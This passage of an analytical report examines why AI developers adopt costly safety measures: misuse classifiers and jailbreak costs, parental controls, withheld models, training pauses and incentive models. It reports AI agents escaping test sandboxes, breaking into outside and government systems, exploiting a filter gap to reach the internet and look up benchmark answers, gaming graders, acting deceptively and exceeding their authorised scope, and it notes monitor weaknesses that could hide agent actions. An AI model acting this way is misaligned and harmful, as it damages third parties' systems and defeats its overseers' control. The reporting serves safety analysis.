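Breaking the strongest safeguards would cost at least 240 times as much as breaking the weakest. This is the best evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI adopted the measure, since a barely implemented classifier would not have withstood several hundred thousand prompts.

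The dollar figures are rough and apply to a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own tool. For some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Anthropic and OpenAI had let FAR.AI attack earlier versions of their safeguards, so they may have been better prepared for its methods than a company it had never tested. That could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it, because some of the jailbreaks that worked on the weaker models used techniques that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes.

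FAR.AI concludes that weak safeguards are now a choice, because every weakness it found has a known defence that some competitor already uses. I largely agree, but the strongest safeguards took more than a year of steady investment, so a company that starts late cannot catch up at once.

As with weight security, careful companies' spending on safeguards also achieves less when their rivals' safeguards are weak, because someone Claude refuses to help can try Grok next.

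### Protections for teenagers

OpenAI was slower to protect teenagers. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued the company and Altman over their son's suicide, which they said ChatGPT had encouraged. Days later, in early September, OpenAI announced parental controls and other safety changes.

Besides the lawsuit, OpenAI faced pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* reports that they met senior members of OpenAI's legal team in the week of the announcement and told them that safety was not negotiable, especially for children. Both were reviewing OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company and could have delayed or perhaps stopped it. Bonta, California's attorney general, said he expected a response within days or weeks, and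 mentioned fines and criminal prosecution as possible next steps.

OpenAI released the parental controls at the end of September. It had probably begun work on them before the lawsuit, since a company rarely designs such a feature in a week. But it released them so quickly that technical difficulty is a poor explanation for why it hadn't done so earlier.

OpenAI also had earlier evidence of a problem. In its July 2025 system card, it reported how its models handled long, deliberately difficult conversations. When users expressed an intention to harm themselves, ChatGPT agent responded safely 91% of the time and the older model o3 87% of the time. Failures would have been rarer in ordinary conversations, which are easier, but ChatGPT had so many users that even a low rate could affect a lot of people.

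OpenAI began screening every conversation for biological dangers before it introduced parental controls, the opposite of the order we would expect from cost alone. The screening needs continuous computing power, and OpenAI introduced it before anyone was known to have carried out a biological attack with a model's help. Parental controls need far less computing power, but they came after a death and a lawsuit. They may also cost OpenAI money, because teenagers whose parents can restrict ChatGPT will probably use it less. But OpenAI had also written down in advance which biological abilities would require new safeguards, and its framework for severe risks had no such rule for teenagers in distress.

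### Costly measures that outsiders can see

Misuse classifiers are costly and visible. Anyone with an account can see whether a model refuses a dangerous question, and researchers can measure how hard the refusals are to bypass. These classifiers are therefore a direct test of the claim that developers delay costly measures even when outsiders can see them.

The claim is wrong about Anthropic and OpenAI on this measure. Both took these precautions before they were sure that their models were dangerous, and accepted higher computing costs and some lost goodwill though no law required them to. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) quotes the newsletter Transformer's remark that humanity was "relying on the good graces of AI companies" for such precautions.

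Anthropic never sold the prototype that refused 44% of traffic, although it had withstood thousands of hours of attack. The company added classifiers to a product only after cutting refusals to a level that few customers would notice, and at first the classifiers covered only one type of weapon. The evidence shows that a leading developer will accept considerable computing costs, but not that it will accept losing a large share of its customers.

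xAI fits the claim much better. It announced its safeguards after the release of Grok 4, and a year later Grok 4.5 was still the easiest of the four tested models to break, although the defences were public knowledge by then. Google's result for Gemini 3.1 Pro was also poor for a company with its resources. Visibility evidently did not push either of them to match the leaders, perhaps because nobody had published a comparison like FAR.AI's before July 2026.

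Outsiders can test the classifiers but not the later review of conversations, and AI Lab Watch could not tell whether companies keep the classifiers running all the time. Small errors can matter. During tests of Anthropic's prototype, a fault in the set-up let participants read up to 128 more tokens, or roughly 100 words, after the classifier had flagged an answer.

Anthropic and OpenAI have done better on misuse than on protecting their weights from states, but this doesn't show that visibility made the difference. AI Lab Watch considers misuse by customers a much easier problem to solve, and the falling cost of classifiers supports this view. Companies may have adopted classifiers because outsiders could check them, because the engineering was manageable, or because blocking questions about viruses costs far less than building an isolated data centre.

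## Models withheld and training paused

Withholding a finished model and pausing the training of the next one are among the most expensive safety measures a developer can take, because the developer loses revenue or time. A misuse classifier, by contrast, lets the developer keep selling its model. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld models or paused training several times in 2026, the same year Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause.

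| Case in 2026 | What the company stopped | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, from April | General release | About two months | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, with filters against hacking |
| OpenAI, July and August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | Stricter isolation and monitoring |
| Anthropic, July and August | Hacking tests and risky training environments | Several weeks for the environments | Software that blocks escape attempts, and new rules for outside testers |
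| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Six to eleven days | Repairs to its network controls |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The release | For good | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It cited the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access to companies that build or defend important software, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair their products before attackers had similar capabilities. It also offered these partners up to $100 million of free use.

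The main cost was the revenue Anthropic could have earned from everyone else. No outsider can calculate this, but it was probably large, because customers pay most for the strongest model. Anthropic could still sell its Opus models in the meantime.

Anthropic lifted the restriction only in part. In June, it released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that block requests for hacking help, such as writing malicious software. It gave selected partners Claude Mythos 5, which runs without those safeguards (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Ordinary customers waited about two months for Fable 5 and still cannot use Mythos 5.

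In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes as more capable than Mythos 5. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic has no plans to release it. A company may withhold a model because it costs too much to run or because a better one is nearly ready, so without a stated safety reason, Model 2 is weak evidence of restraint.

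### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A US government order suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, the same month the company released it. Customers were using the model again by the end of August. Because Anthropic had no choice about the suspension, it is not evidence of whether the company would willingly withhold a model.

No government ordered any of the five stops in the table, and the federal government was discouraging them. In the week of OpenAI's September pause, President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

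Some of the stops were less voluntary than others. Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI in June and later asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks. A Senate hearing on rogue AI agents was due the week OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*. OpenAI would also have taken a legal risk under California's law on safety frameworks if it had ignored its own rules for dangerous models. A company that expects to be forced to act may do so early to avoid or soften the requirement.

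### OpenAI's summer pause

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code and then decided case by case what else could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, including some training of GPT-6 Astra.

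OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: the attack, and preliminary evidence that Astra might reach "Critical" in hacking, the highest level in OpenAI's framework. Astra had taken no part in the attack.

OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, and restarted it on 28 August. It did not say when the hold began. If the hold began on 20 July, when OpenAI discovered what its agents had done, it lasted 39 days. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

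OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The pause itself may have cost much more. If a company spends $5 billion a year on computing power for research and training, a two-week pause would waste about $190 million if all the machines sat idle, or about $48 million if three quarters of them did other work. OpenAI kept other research going, so the lower figure is the better guide.

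Some of the expense continues after the pause. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools for its stronger models. It estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are supposed to stop the activity.

OpenAI also delayed Astra's release and limited what it could sell. The public version refuses advanced hacking work, which OpenAI acknowledged would obstruct some legitimate defensive work by businesses and agencies, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

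OpenAI published evidence that the extra work had changed the model. It built a test from ExploitGym's hardest tasks and added tempting security systems that a model could attack instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed and ran the test itself.

### Anthropic's pauses before and after July

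Anthropic's summer pause began after it found that its models had broken into real systems during external hacking tests. It stopped external hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one defence, configuring the test environment correctly. It now uses a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person.

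It also paused training in its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a simulated workplace with tasks for the model and a program that scores the results. By 31 August, most of this training had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better classifier.

Anthropic's largest known diversion of staff came earlier, in early April, when its security team began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, some researchers left their work on training, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

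If those 150 engineers each cost $500,000 a year and spent three months on the work, their time cost about $19 million. Anthropic may have lost more than that in sales from the features they did not build. Their work left the company with outgoing traffic blocked by default, fewer accounts with permanent access to model weights, and tighter isolation for its workloads.

Anthropic had also interrupted training before the July incidents. In February, it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to tailor its output to its grader. For example, the model wrote notes to an imaginary "reviewer" and added excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or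 rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

Anthropic later tested the effects of such environments by deliberately training a model on 80 that were open to cheating. In simulations based partly on that summer's incidents, the model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other systems, including those of outside companies. Anthropic's commercial models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment gives a technical reason to think that the freeze reduced a real danger, though the commercial models had still broken into real systems in July's disclosed cases.

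### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September, OpenAI gave an agent the training task of identifying a person from biographical clues. The agent was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. When the search tool returned useless results, the agent wrote code to query other search engines, but the queries failed. It then guessed that the question came from BrowseComp, a public test of web research, and searched the stored copy for that test's answers. It also found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a program can look up, and used the gap to reach a public chatbot.

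OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI decided never to resume training that model, although the reward system had correctly penalised the model's actions.

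OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, ending the September pause. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* repeats the company's count of 11 days, which starts with the incident on 20 September. Condon dates the decision on the wider pause to 25 September, which would make that pause six days long.

OpenAI spent part of the pause testing its own defences by telling teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments. Some succeeded, finding previously unknown flaws in widely used software, moving between systems and reaching the internet. The company says it fixed the weaknesses they found, and that it found no easy way for an agent to reach the internet without being detected by its monitors.

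OpenAI alone decided when it was safe to resume training, and outsiders learned about the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had published weaknesses from their summer review of OpenAI's monitoring, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

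### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was less likely than before to give up on hard tasks. But it did not meet OpenAI's standard for staying within its authorised scope or for telling users clearly what work it had done, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. The model was also more deceptive than its predecessor and did worse on two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal did not identify, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

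The news came at a bad time for OpenAI, a day before its annual developer conference and on the same day Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI kept the underlying model for further reinforcement learning, so it did not lose everything it had spent on training.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, at most two months after the date planned for its shelved predecessor. In the meantime, OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, opens with better results on professional work, and the new Astra's main prices are 20% lower than GPT-6 Astra's. OpenAI therefore lost some weeks of sales and was embarrassed in front of developers, but the shelving probably did little lasting damage to its position.

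OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra higher danger ratings than any earlier public model, rating it Critical in hacking and High in biology and chemistry. It was also the company's first public model to reach High in AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). In response, OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters. CoinGape's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades* adds that the new monitoring is meant to catch unauthorised actions while the model works.

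Better monitoring can limit the harm from a model that exceeds its instructions, but it does not make the model more honest. Neither InfoCity nor CoinGape reports GPT-6.2 Astra's results on the two evaluations that counted against GPT-6.1. OpenAI had planned to fix the problem with further training, and may have done so.

### The retreat from pause pledges

Anthropic promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, to pause training more powerful models or delay releasing them whenever it could not meet the safety standards they required. By 2025, the policy also covered models still in training. If one matched or surpassed a model that needed stronger security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place.

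Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general pledge. Anthropic now commits to delay development only if it has a significant lead over its competitors and considers the risk of catastrophe significant. If it is level with its competitors, it has not committed to delay, however dangerous its models become.

Anthropic's main argument was that stopping alone would achieve little. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training while competitors raced ahead. This is a serious argument, since a company that pauses alone gives up influence and may leave the overall danger almost unchanged. But Anthropic knew about competition when it made the pledge in 2023, and the pledge was valuable because it would have applied when stopping put the company at a disadvantage.

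The other developers had kept some flexibility too, partly through clauses that let OpenAI and Google DeepMind do less if their competitors did less. Their promises to stop were also conditional.

- **OpenAI** wrote in its 2025 framework that it would halt the development of a model with Critical abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. A former employee, Steven Adler, noticed that OpenAI had stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models and had left this out of its list of changes.
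- **Google DeepMind** wrote that it might put release or further development on hold if a model reached a dangerous threshold before protections were ready.
- **Meta** wrote in 2025 that it would stop developing a model that could uniquely enable a catastrophe if it could not reduce the risk. It replaced that framework in April 2026.

Astra was the first real test of OpenAI's rule for Critical models. On 1 September, after restricting work on the model for several weeks, the company declared in a single post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. A developer that judges both a model's danger and its safeguards can avoid ever officially finding that a model fails the rule.

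All four companies remain signatories of the Seoul commitments, which include a promise to withhold models that no safeguard makes acceptable. OpenAI also still promises, in general terms, to respond appropriately if it cannot sufficiently safeguard a system, including by "slowing or stopping" work on it. The company presents its summer pause as an example of keeping this promise.

### Why a company might drop the promise and still pause

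Much of the apparent contradiction comes from the difference in length between the pauses of 2026 and the pause that Anthropic's old policy could have required. That policy would eventually have required protection against theft by states. If that protection takes two years to build and a model needs it today, a company that kept the pledge would stop for two years. The pauses of 2026 lasted from a few days to several weeks. Anthropic's training delay of November, the longest that either company has announced, was to last at least six weeks.

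A company can also choose when a particular pause starts, what work it covers and when it ends. OpenAI continued smaller-scale research in August, and Anthropic continued its least risky training. Anthropic's general pledge would have left it much less discretion. It removed the pledge in February, and in April announced a model that it considered too dangerous for general release. The short gap suggests that Anthropic may have expected the pledge to become costly soon.

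In its August post, Anthropic distinguishes a company's own decisions to put safety before speed from industry-wide coordination, which it says must be verifiable. It cites its pauses as examples of such decisions and asks governments and competitors to help with coordination. This position is consistent with its reasons for changing the policy. It also leaves Anthropic free to decide case by case how much delay to accept for safety.

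### Embarrassment, self-interest or a judgement of risk

Public embarrassment explains much of the timing at OpenAI. The company kept testing despite the warning signs of May and early July, and cut off network access only after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in. Nolan (2026) reports that another swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Some employees said they had known for weeks. OpenAI is not known to have paused training after the wiki incident while it was still secret.

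Anthropic also acted soon after an embarrassing disclosure by its rival OpenAI. It began to review its test records two days later, on 23 July, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress.

Embarrassment may not have been OpenAI's only motive, because an attack that makes the news is also evidence of danger. OpenAI learned from Hugging Face that its agents could do far more harm than it had assumed. In September, it stopped the affected training run because of what the agent had done. The wider pause is more consistent with embarrassment, since OpenAI announced it hours after disclosing that its agents had misbehaved on government websites.

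Embarrassment is a poor explanation for Anthropic's February rollback because the rollback followed an internal finding. It is harder to tell whether embarrassment prompted the security effort in April. Anthropic attributes that effort to the growing use of agents and to the value of Mythos to attackers, but weeks earlier it had leaked the source code of Claude Code and information about Mythos.

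Self-interest clearly played a part in several cases. Stronger isolation protects a company's secrets as well as the public. Anthropic's 150 engineers worked on reliability, which customers notice. Restricting Mythos Preview made it harder for rivals to copy its answers, saved computing power and advertised the model's abilities. A model that cheats in training or misreports what it has done is also a worse product. Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* quotes Altman telling customers, when Astra came out, that the extra time spent on safety had been "worth the wait".

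OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra on the eve of its conference, although there was no known accident involving the model. It could have released the model with warnings and improved it later, as software companies often do. It also discarded the model from the September incident and accepted a lasting increase in computing costs for monitoring. Sales alone do not explain these decisions well, and they are the best evidence that people at OpenAI judged the risk real and acted on it.

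Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview is the strongest evidence that it will adopt a costly safety measure. Customers wanted the finished model, no law required Anthropic to withhold it, and no known accident with the model had forced the decision. Anthropic was less careful where outsiders weren't looking. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors.

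A sincere judgement of risk therefore seems the best explanation for the two withheld models, though in both cases the company also had something to gain. The danger behind OpenAI's training pauses was real, but the company had known about part of it for weeks, and publicity probably determined when it paused training.

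## Why cost and visibility matter, and what overrides them

Publicity probably determined when OpenAI paused training, but nobody forced Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. An explanation of how developers choose safety measures should cover both cases. The usual explanation is that developers respond to incentives.

That argument has four premises. A developer has limited money, computing power and staff time, so whatever it uses for safety is unavailable for its products. Customers, governments and journalists reward or punish a developer only for what they know it does. The developer cannot easily show them its internal measures. It adopts a measure only if it gains more than it gives up. If all four are true, developers will adopt cheap, visible measures first and costly, invisible ones last.

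The evidence supports the first two premises well. For example, Anthropic postponed work on its isolated research environment because it needed the same people to fix more urgent weaknesses. Brundage gives the main reason to believe the third premise in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*. Evidence that would convince outsiders may also expose trade secrets, private data or security weaknesses. He expects companies to cut more corners when they can't see whether their rivals are careful. But he sees some hope, because inspectors already check chemical factories for weapons production without revealing the owners' secrets. If a law required every company to share the same information, no company would have to expose itself alone.

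The fourth premise is the weakest, because the people who run AI companies may care about safety even when it does not pay.

### A formula for adoption

The argument fits into a simple formula, which is this report's own simplification. A developer adopts a measure when

v × R + p > c

Here v is the chance that outsiders can tell whether the measure is in place, and R is the company's reward if they see that it has complied, including any penalty it avoids. The private benefit, p, is what the measure is worth to the company even if nobody else learns of it, and c is the measure's cost. R, p and c are in the same arbitrary unit.

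| Measure | v | R | p | c | v × R + p | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety policy | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | Yes |
| Review of staff use of internal models | 0.1 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | No |
| Weight security | 0.1 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 3 | No |
| Weight security with outside audits | 0.8 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 10 | Yes |
| Weight security when the company fears copying | 0.1 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 9 | Yes |

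The published policy and the internal review cost the same and would earn the same reward if outsiders noticed them. The company neglects the review only because outsiders have a one-in-ten chance of noticing it.

Weight security falls 5 short of being worth adopting. Audits close that gap by making outsiders eight times as likely to know whether the company has it. Fear of copying closes it without outsiders, because the company then wants the protection for itself. Larger penalties would be a poor substitute for audits, because the penalty R would have to rise from 10 to more than 60 if visibility v stayed at 0.1. With R still at 10, v would only have to rise above 0.6.

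All these numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones, so with hindsight anyone could choose values that make the formula fit any decision. It is more useful to ask whether one of the terms changed shortly before the developer acted. v should also include the chance that outsiders find out later. Hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have known in June 2026 that many of its agents shared one login, but by September millions of people could read about it.

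### Work that outsiders can only partly measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines a similar problem in employment, where an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. Its main example is a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not measure.

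In the simplest version of the model, a teacher has one measured task and one unmeasured task. Let B₁ be the value to the employer of slightly more effort on the measured task, and B₂ the value of slightly more on the unmeasured one. Let k be the amount of unmeasured work that the teacher drops for each extra unit of measured work. If the measurement is exact, the best bonus for the measured task is

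B₁ − k × B₂

Suppose both kinds of work are worth 10 and k is 0.6. The best bonus is then 4, because each extra unit of test preparation adds 10 but reduces the value of the unmeasured work by 6. If the unmeasured work is worth 20 instead, the best bonus is −2, so the employer should discourage test preparation. If the two tasks help each other, k is negative. With k at −0.3 and both tasks worth 10, the best bonus rises to 13.

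For AI, the public is roughly in the employer's position and the developer is in the teacher's. Published frameworks and system cards are the measured work, and internal monitoring is unmeasured. If k is positive, praising companies for their documents could make the companies less safe.

There is little evidence that this has happened. Writing a system card takes little time from the engineers who protect model weights. A company also has to run tests before it can report their results, so k is probably negative for some measures. Product development is the more serious competitor for staff and chips. Developers can measure sales and benchmark scores precisely, and investors reward both.

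Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also suggests remedies other than better measurement. An employer can weaken the rewards for the competing task, which shared safety standards would do by reducing what a company gains from rushing. The employer can also assign the unmeasured work to different people, so that no one neglects it for the measured work. OpenAI did this with its Superalignment team, but the team's trouble getting chips suggests that separation doesn't help much if the people who reward product work also control the team's budget.

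### Why cheap promises persuade few people

A measure's cost can make it more convincing, but the formula counts cost only as an obstacle. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) points out that a company can send a cheap signal of good intentions without changing its behaviour much, while an expensive signal may prevent it from competing successfully. A careless company can publish a vague framework almost as easily as a careful company can, so the framework is weak evidence of which kind of company wrote it.

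CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes four kinds of costly signal according to how the sender pays.

| Signal | How the sender pays | Example for AI | Case among developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Loses credibility if it breaks a public commitment | A promise to test models | Anthropic's 2023 pause pledge |
| Sunk cost | Pays from the start | Large investments in test facilities | Isolated networks for research |
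| Installment cost | Keeps paying in future | Continuing verification of AI systems | OpenAI's monitoring of training, at about 20% more computing power for the monitored models |
| Reducible cost | Pays at first but can recover some of it later | Investment in models that are easier to interpret | Misuse classifiers |

The record suggests that tying hands is the least reliable of these for the largest commitments. Anthropic was criticized for removing its pause pledge after two and a half years, but it is not known to have lost much business. Backing down evidently did the company less harm than it expected from keeping the promise.

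A company may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on an isolated network, but this sunk cost is a poor signal if outsiders cannot see what the company built. Auditors would therefore help careful companies as well as the public, because the companies would get credit for what they spend.

### Self-regulation in the chemical industry

In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that all its members had to adopt. The programme listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for cutting emissions. Companies assessed themselves, and the association had expelled nobody for poor performance by the time researchers examined the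 results.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members using the emissions that factories must report to the US government. Their data covered 3,606 sites between 1987 and 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and allowed for each site's size and type of production. Companies that polluted more than expected for their size and sector were more likely to be members. Members then improved no faster than other companies, and in some tests they improved more slowly.

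King and Lenox found no evidence that joining the programme made a company cleaner, but they do not claim that it made members worse. The gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for lasting differences between companies, and members may have looked dirtier because they reported more honestly. Emissions across the industry also fell by nearly half during the period.

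According to research that King and Lenox cite, the American nuclear industry did better with its own programme. The industry had few companies and limited competition, and a government regulator backed the programme. The industry's association twice passed its findings about a member to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who are independent of the industry but know enough to judge it.

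In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that the association later added outside verification and a way of disciplining companies to Responsible Care, and that his more recent research suggests this helped. He also credits his own study with prompting the change, so he isn't a neutral judge of the result.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum scored much better on the White House commitments than companies outside it, an encouraging contrast with Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program, which attracted the dirtier companies. But the AI scores are based on the companies' own disclosures, while King and Lenox could check the chemical industry's promises against legally required emissions reports. Nobody has comparable records of how well AI developers protect their model weights or monitor their agents.

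### What came before the exceptions

Developers have adopted several measures that we would expect them to delay, based on the incentive argument. Five changes could explain this. Laws and official pressure raise the reward for complying. Incidents and lawsuits do too, and they also make failures visible. A measure may start to benefit the developer directly, or it may become cheaper. An earlier commitment or pressure from staff may also make doing nothing worse for the developer.

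In the table, "main" means that the cause came before the decision and explains it well. "Partial" means that the cause came before the decision and probably contributed to it. A dash means there is no good evidence for that cause.

| Case | Law or official pressure | Incident or lawsuit | Private benefit | Lower cost | Earlier commitment or staff pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI keeps models' reasoning out of their rewards, 2024 | – | – | Main | – | Partial |
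| OpenAI tightens its security, 2025 | – | – | Main | – | – |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | – | – | Partial | Partial | Main |
| OpenAI screens for biological dangers, July 2025 | – | – | – | – | Main |
| OpenAI's parental controls, September 2025 | Partial | Main | – | – | – |
| Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview, April 2026 | – | – | Partial | – | – |
| OpenAI's pause, July and August 2026 | Partial | Main | Partial | – | Partial |
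| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Partial | Partial | Partial | – | Partial |
| Anthropic gives METR employee-like access, October 2026 | Partial | Partial | – | – | Main |

These ratings are judgements, and someone else might change a few of them. The order of events is more certain, and it rules out several explanations that seem plausible.

**Laws** came too late to be the main cause of any of the nine cases. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's code of practice appeared in July 2025. By then Anthropic had already released a model with classifiers, and OpenAI, after months of testing, was a week from launching its biological screening. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027, and Illinois lawmakers have taken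 up frontier AI safety in SB 315. Companies may act before a law binds them, but it would be odd for them to start with measures the law does not require.

Legislation seems to have had more effect on documents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first frameworks before any of these laws existed, but the Future of Life Institute found that all five leading developers published or updated fuller ones as the American and European deadlines approached. SB 53 also requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and OpenAI and Anthropic issued their current whistleblowing policies just after it took effect. The law doesn't require companies to publish these policies, and Google DeepMind and Meta still hadn't by June. The formula would predict this, because requiring a reporting channel doesn't make it visible to the public.

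Officials can also put pressure on a company without a new law. The attorneys general of California and Delaware pressed OpenAI before it released its parental controls. In June 2026 the Commerce Department suspended Claude Fable 5 under an export-control directive. The same month, President Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A company that fears such an order has a reason to hold back a risky model itself, but Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, two months before the suspension and Trump's order.

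The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, is the closest thing AI has to Responsible Care. The one-page accord is voluntary, and the president called it "self-policing", as Crowell & Moring note. It provides for four layers of oversight: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor, and review by the board. In early December the signatories agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

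An auditor raises v only if somebody who can reward or punish the company learns the result, so an auditor who reports only to the board may hardly change it. The penalty is uncertain too. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the Accord legal force, the kind of threat that helped in the nuclear industry. But Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. That public preference gives companies less reason to fear binding rules.

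The Accord cannot explain Amodei's and Altman's promises of embedded evaluators, which they made on 12 September, 17 days before it. It may have affected how OpenAI carried out its promise, since the company cited the Accord when it announced its four outside assessors in November. ITPro reads this as an admission that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, but OpenAI wrote only that the assessments "support" its commitments.

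**Incidents and lawsuits** have the clearest link in timing to new safety measures. OpenAI announced parental controls days after the Raine family sued, and cut off its agents' network access days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. After an incident, outsiders learn that a safeguard was missing and get angrier about the next failure. The company also learns that the danger is greater than it thought, which the formula does not capture.

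Lawsuits are slower and mostly concern harm that users can see. The Associated Press reports that by November 2026 at least eight states were suing OpenAI over its chatbot's effects on children and over harmful advice to adults. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack is unusual because it concerns safeguards inside the company. It came almost four months after the attack, so it cannot have caused the summer pause. It probably did not prompt OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors either. OpenAI announced them on the day of the suit, but had said on 9 October that it was finalising the contracts. The state's investigation began before the suit, though, and may have influenced both the pause and the agreements.

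**Private benefit** explains OpenAI's tighter security well, because DeepSeek's competing model had made the value of OpenAI's secrets more obvious. In the formula, p rose while v and R hardly changed. Private benefit also explains why OpenAI didn't base models' training rewards on their reasoning. But it motivates a company only as far as the company's own interest goes, so it gives much less reason to protect against states.

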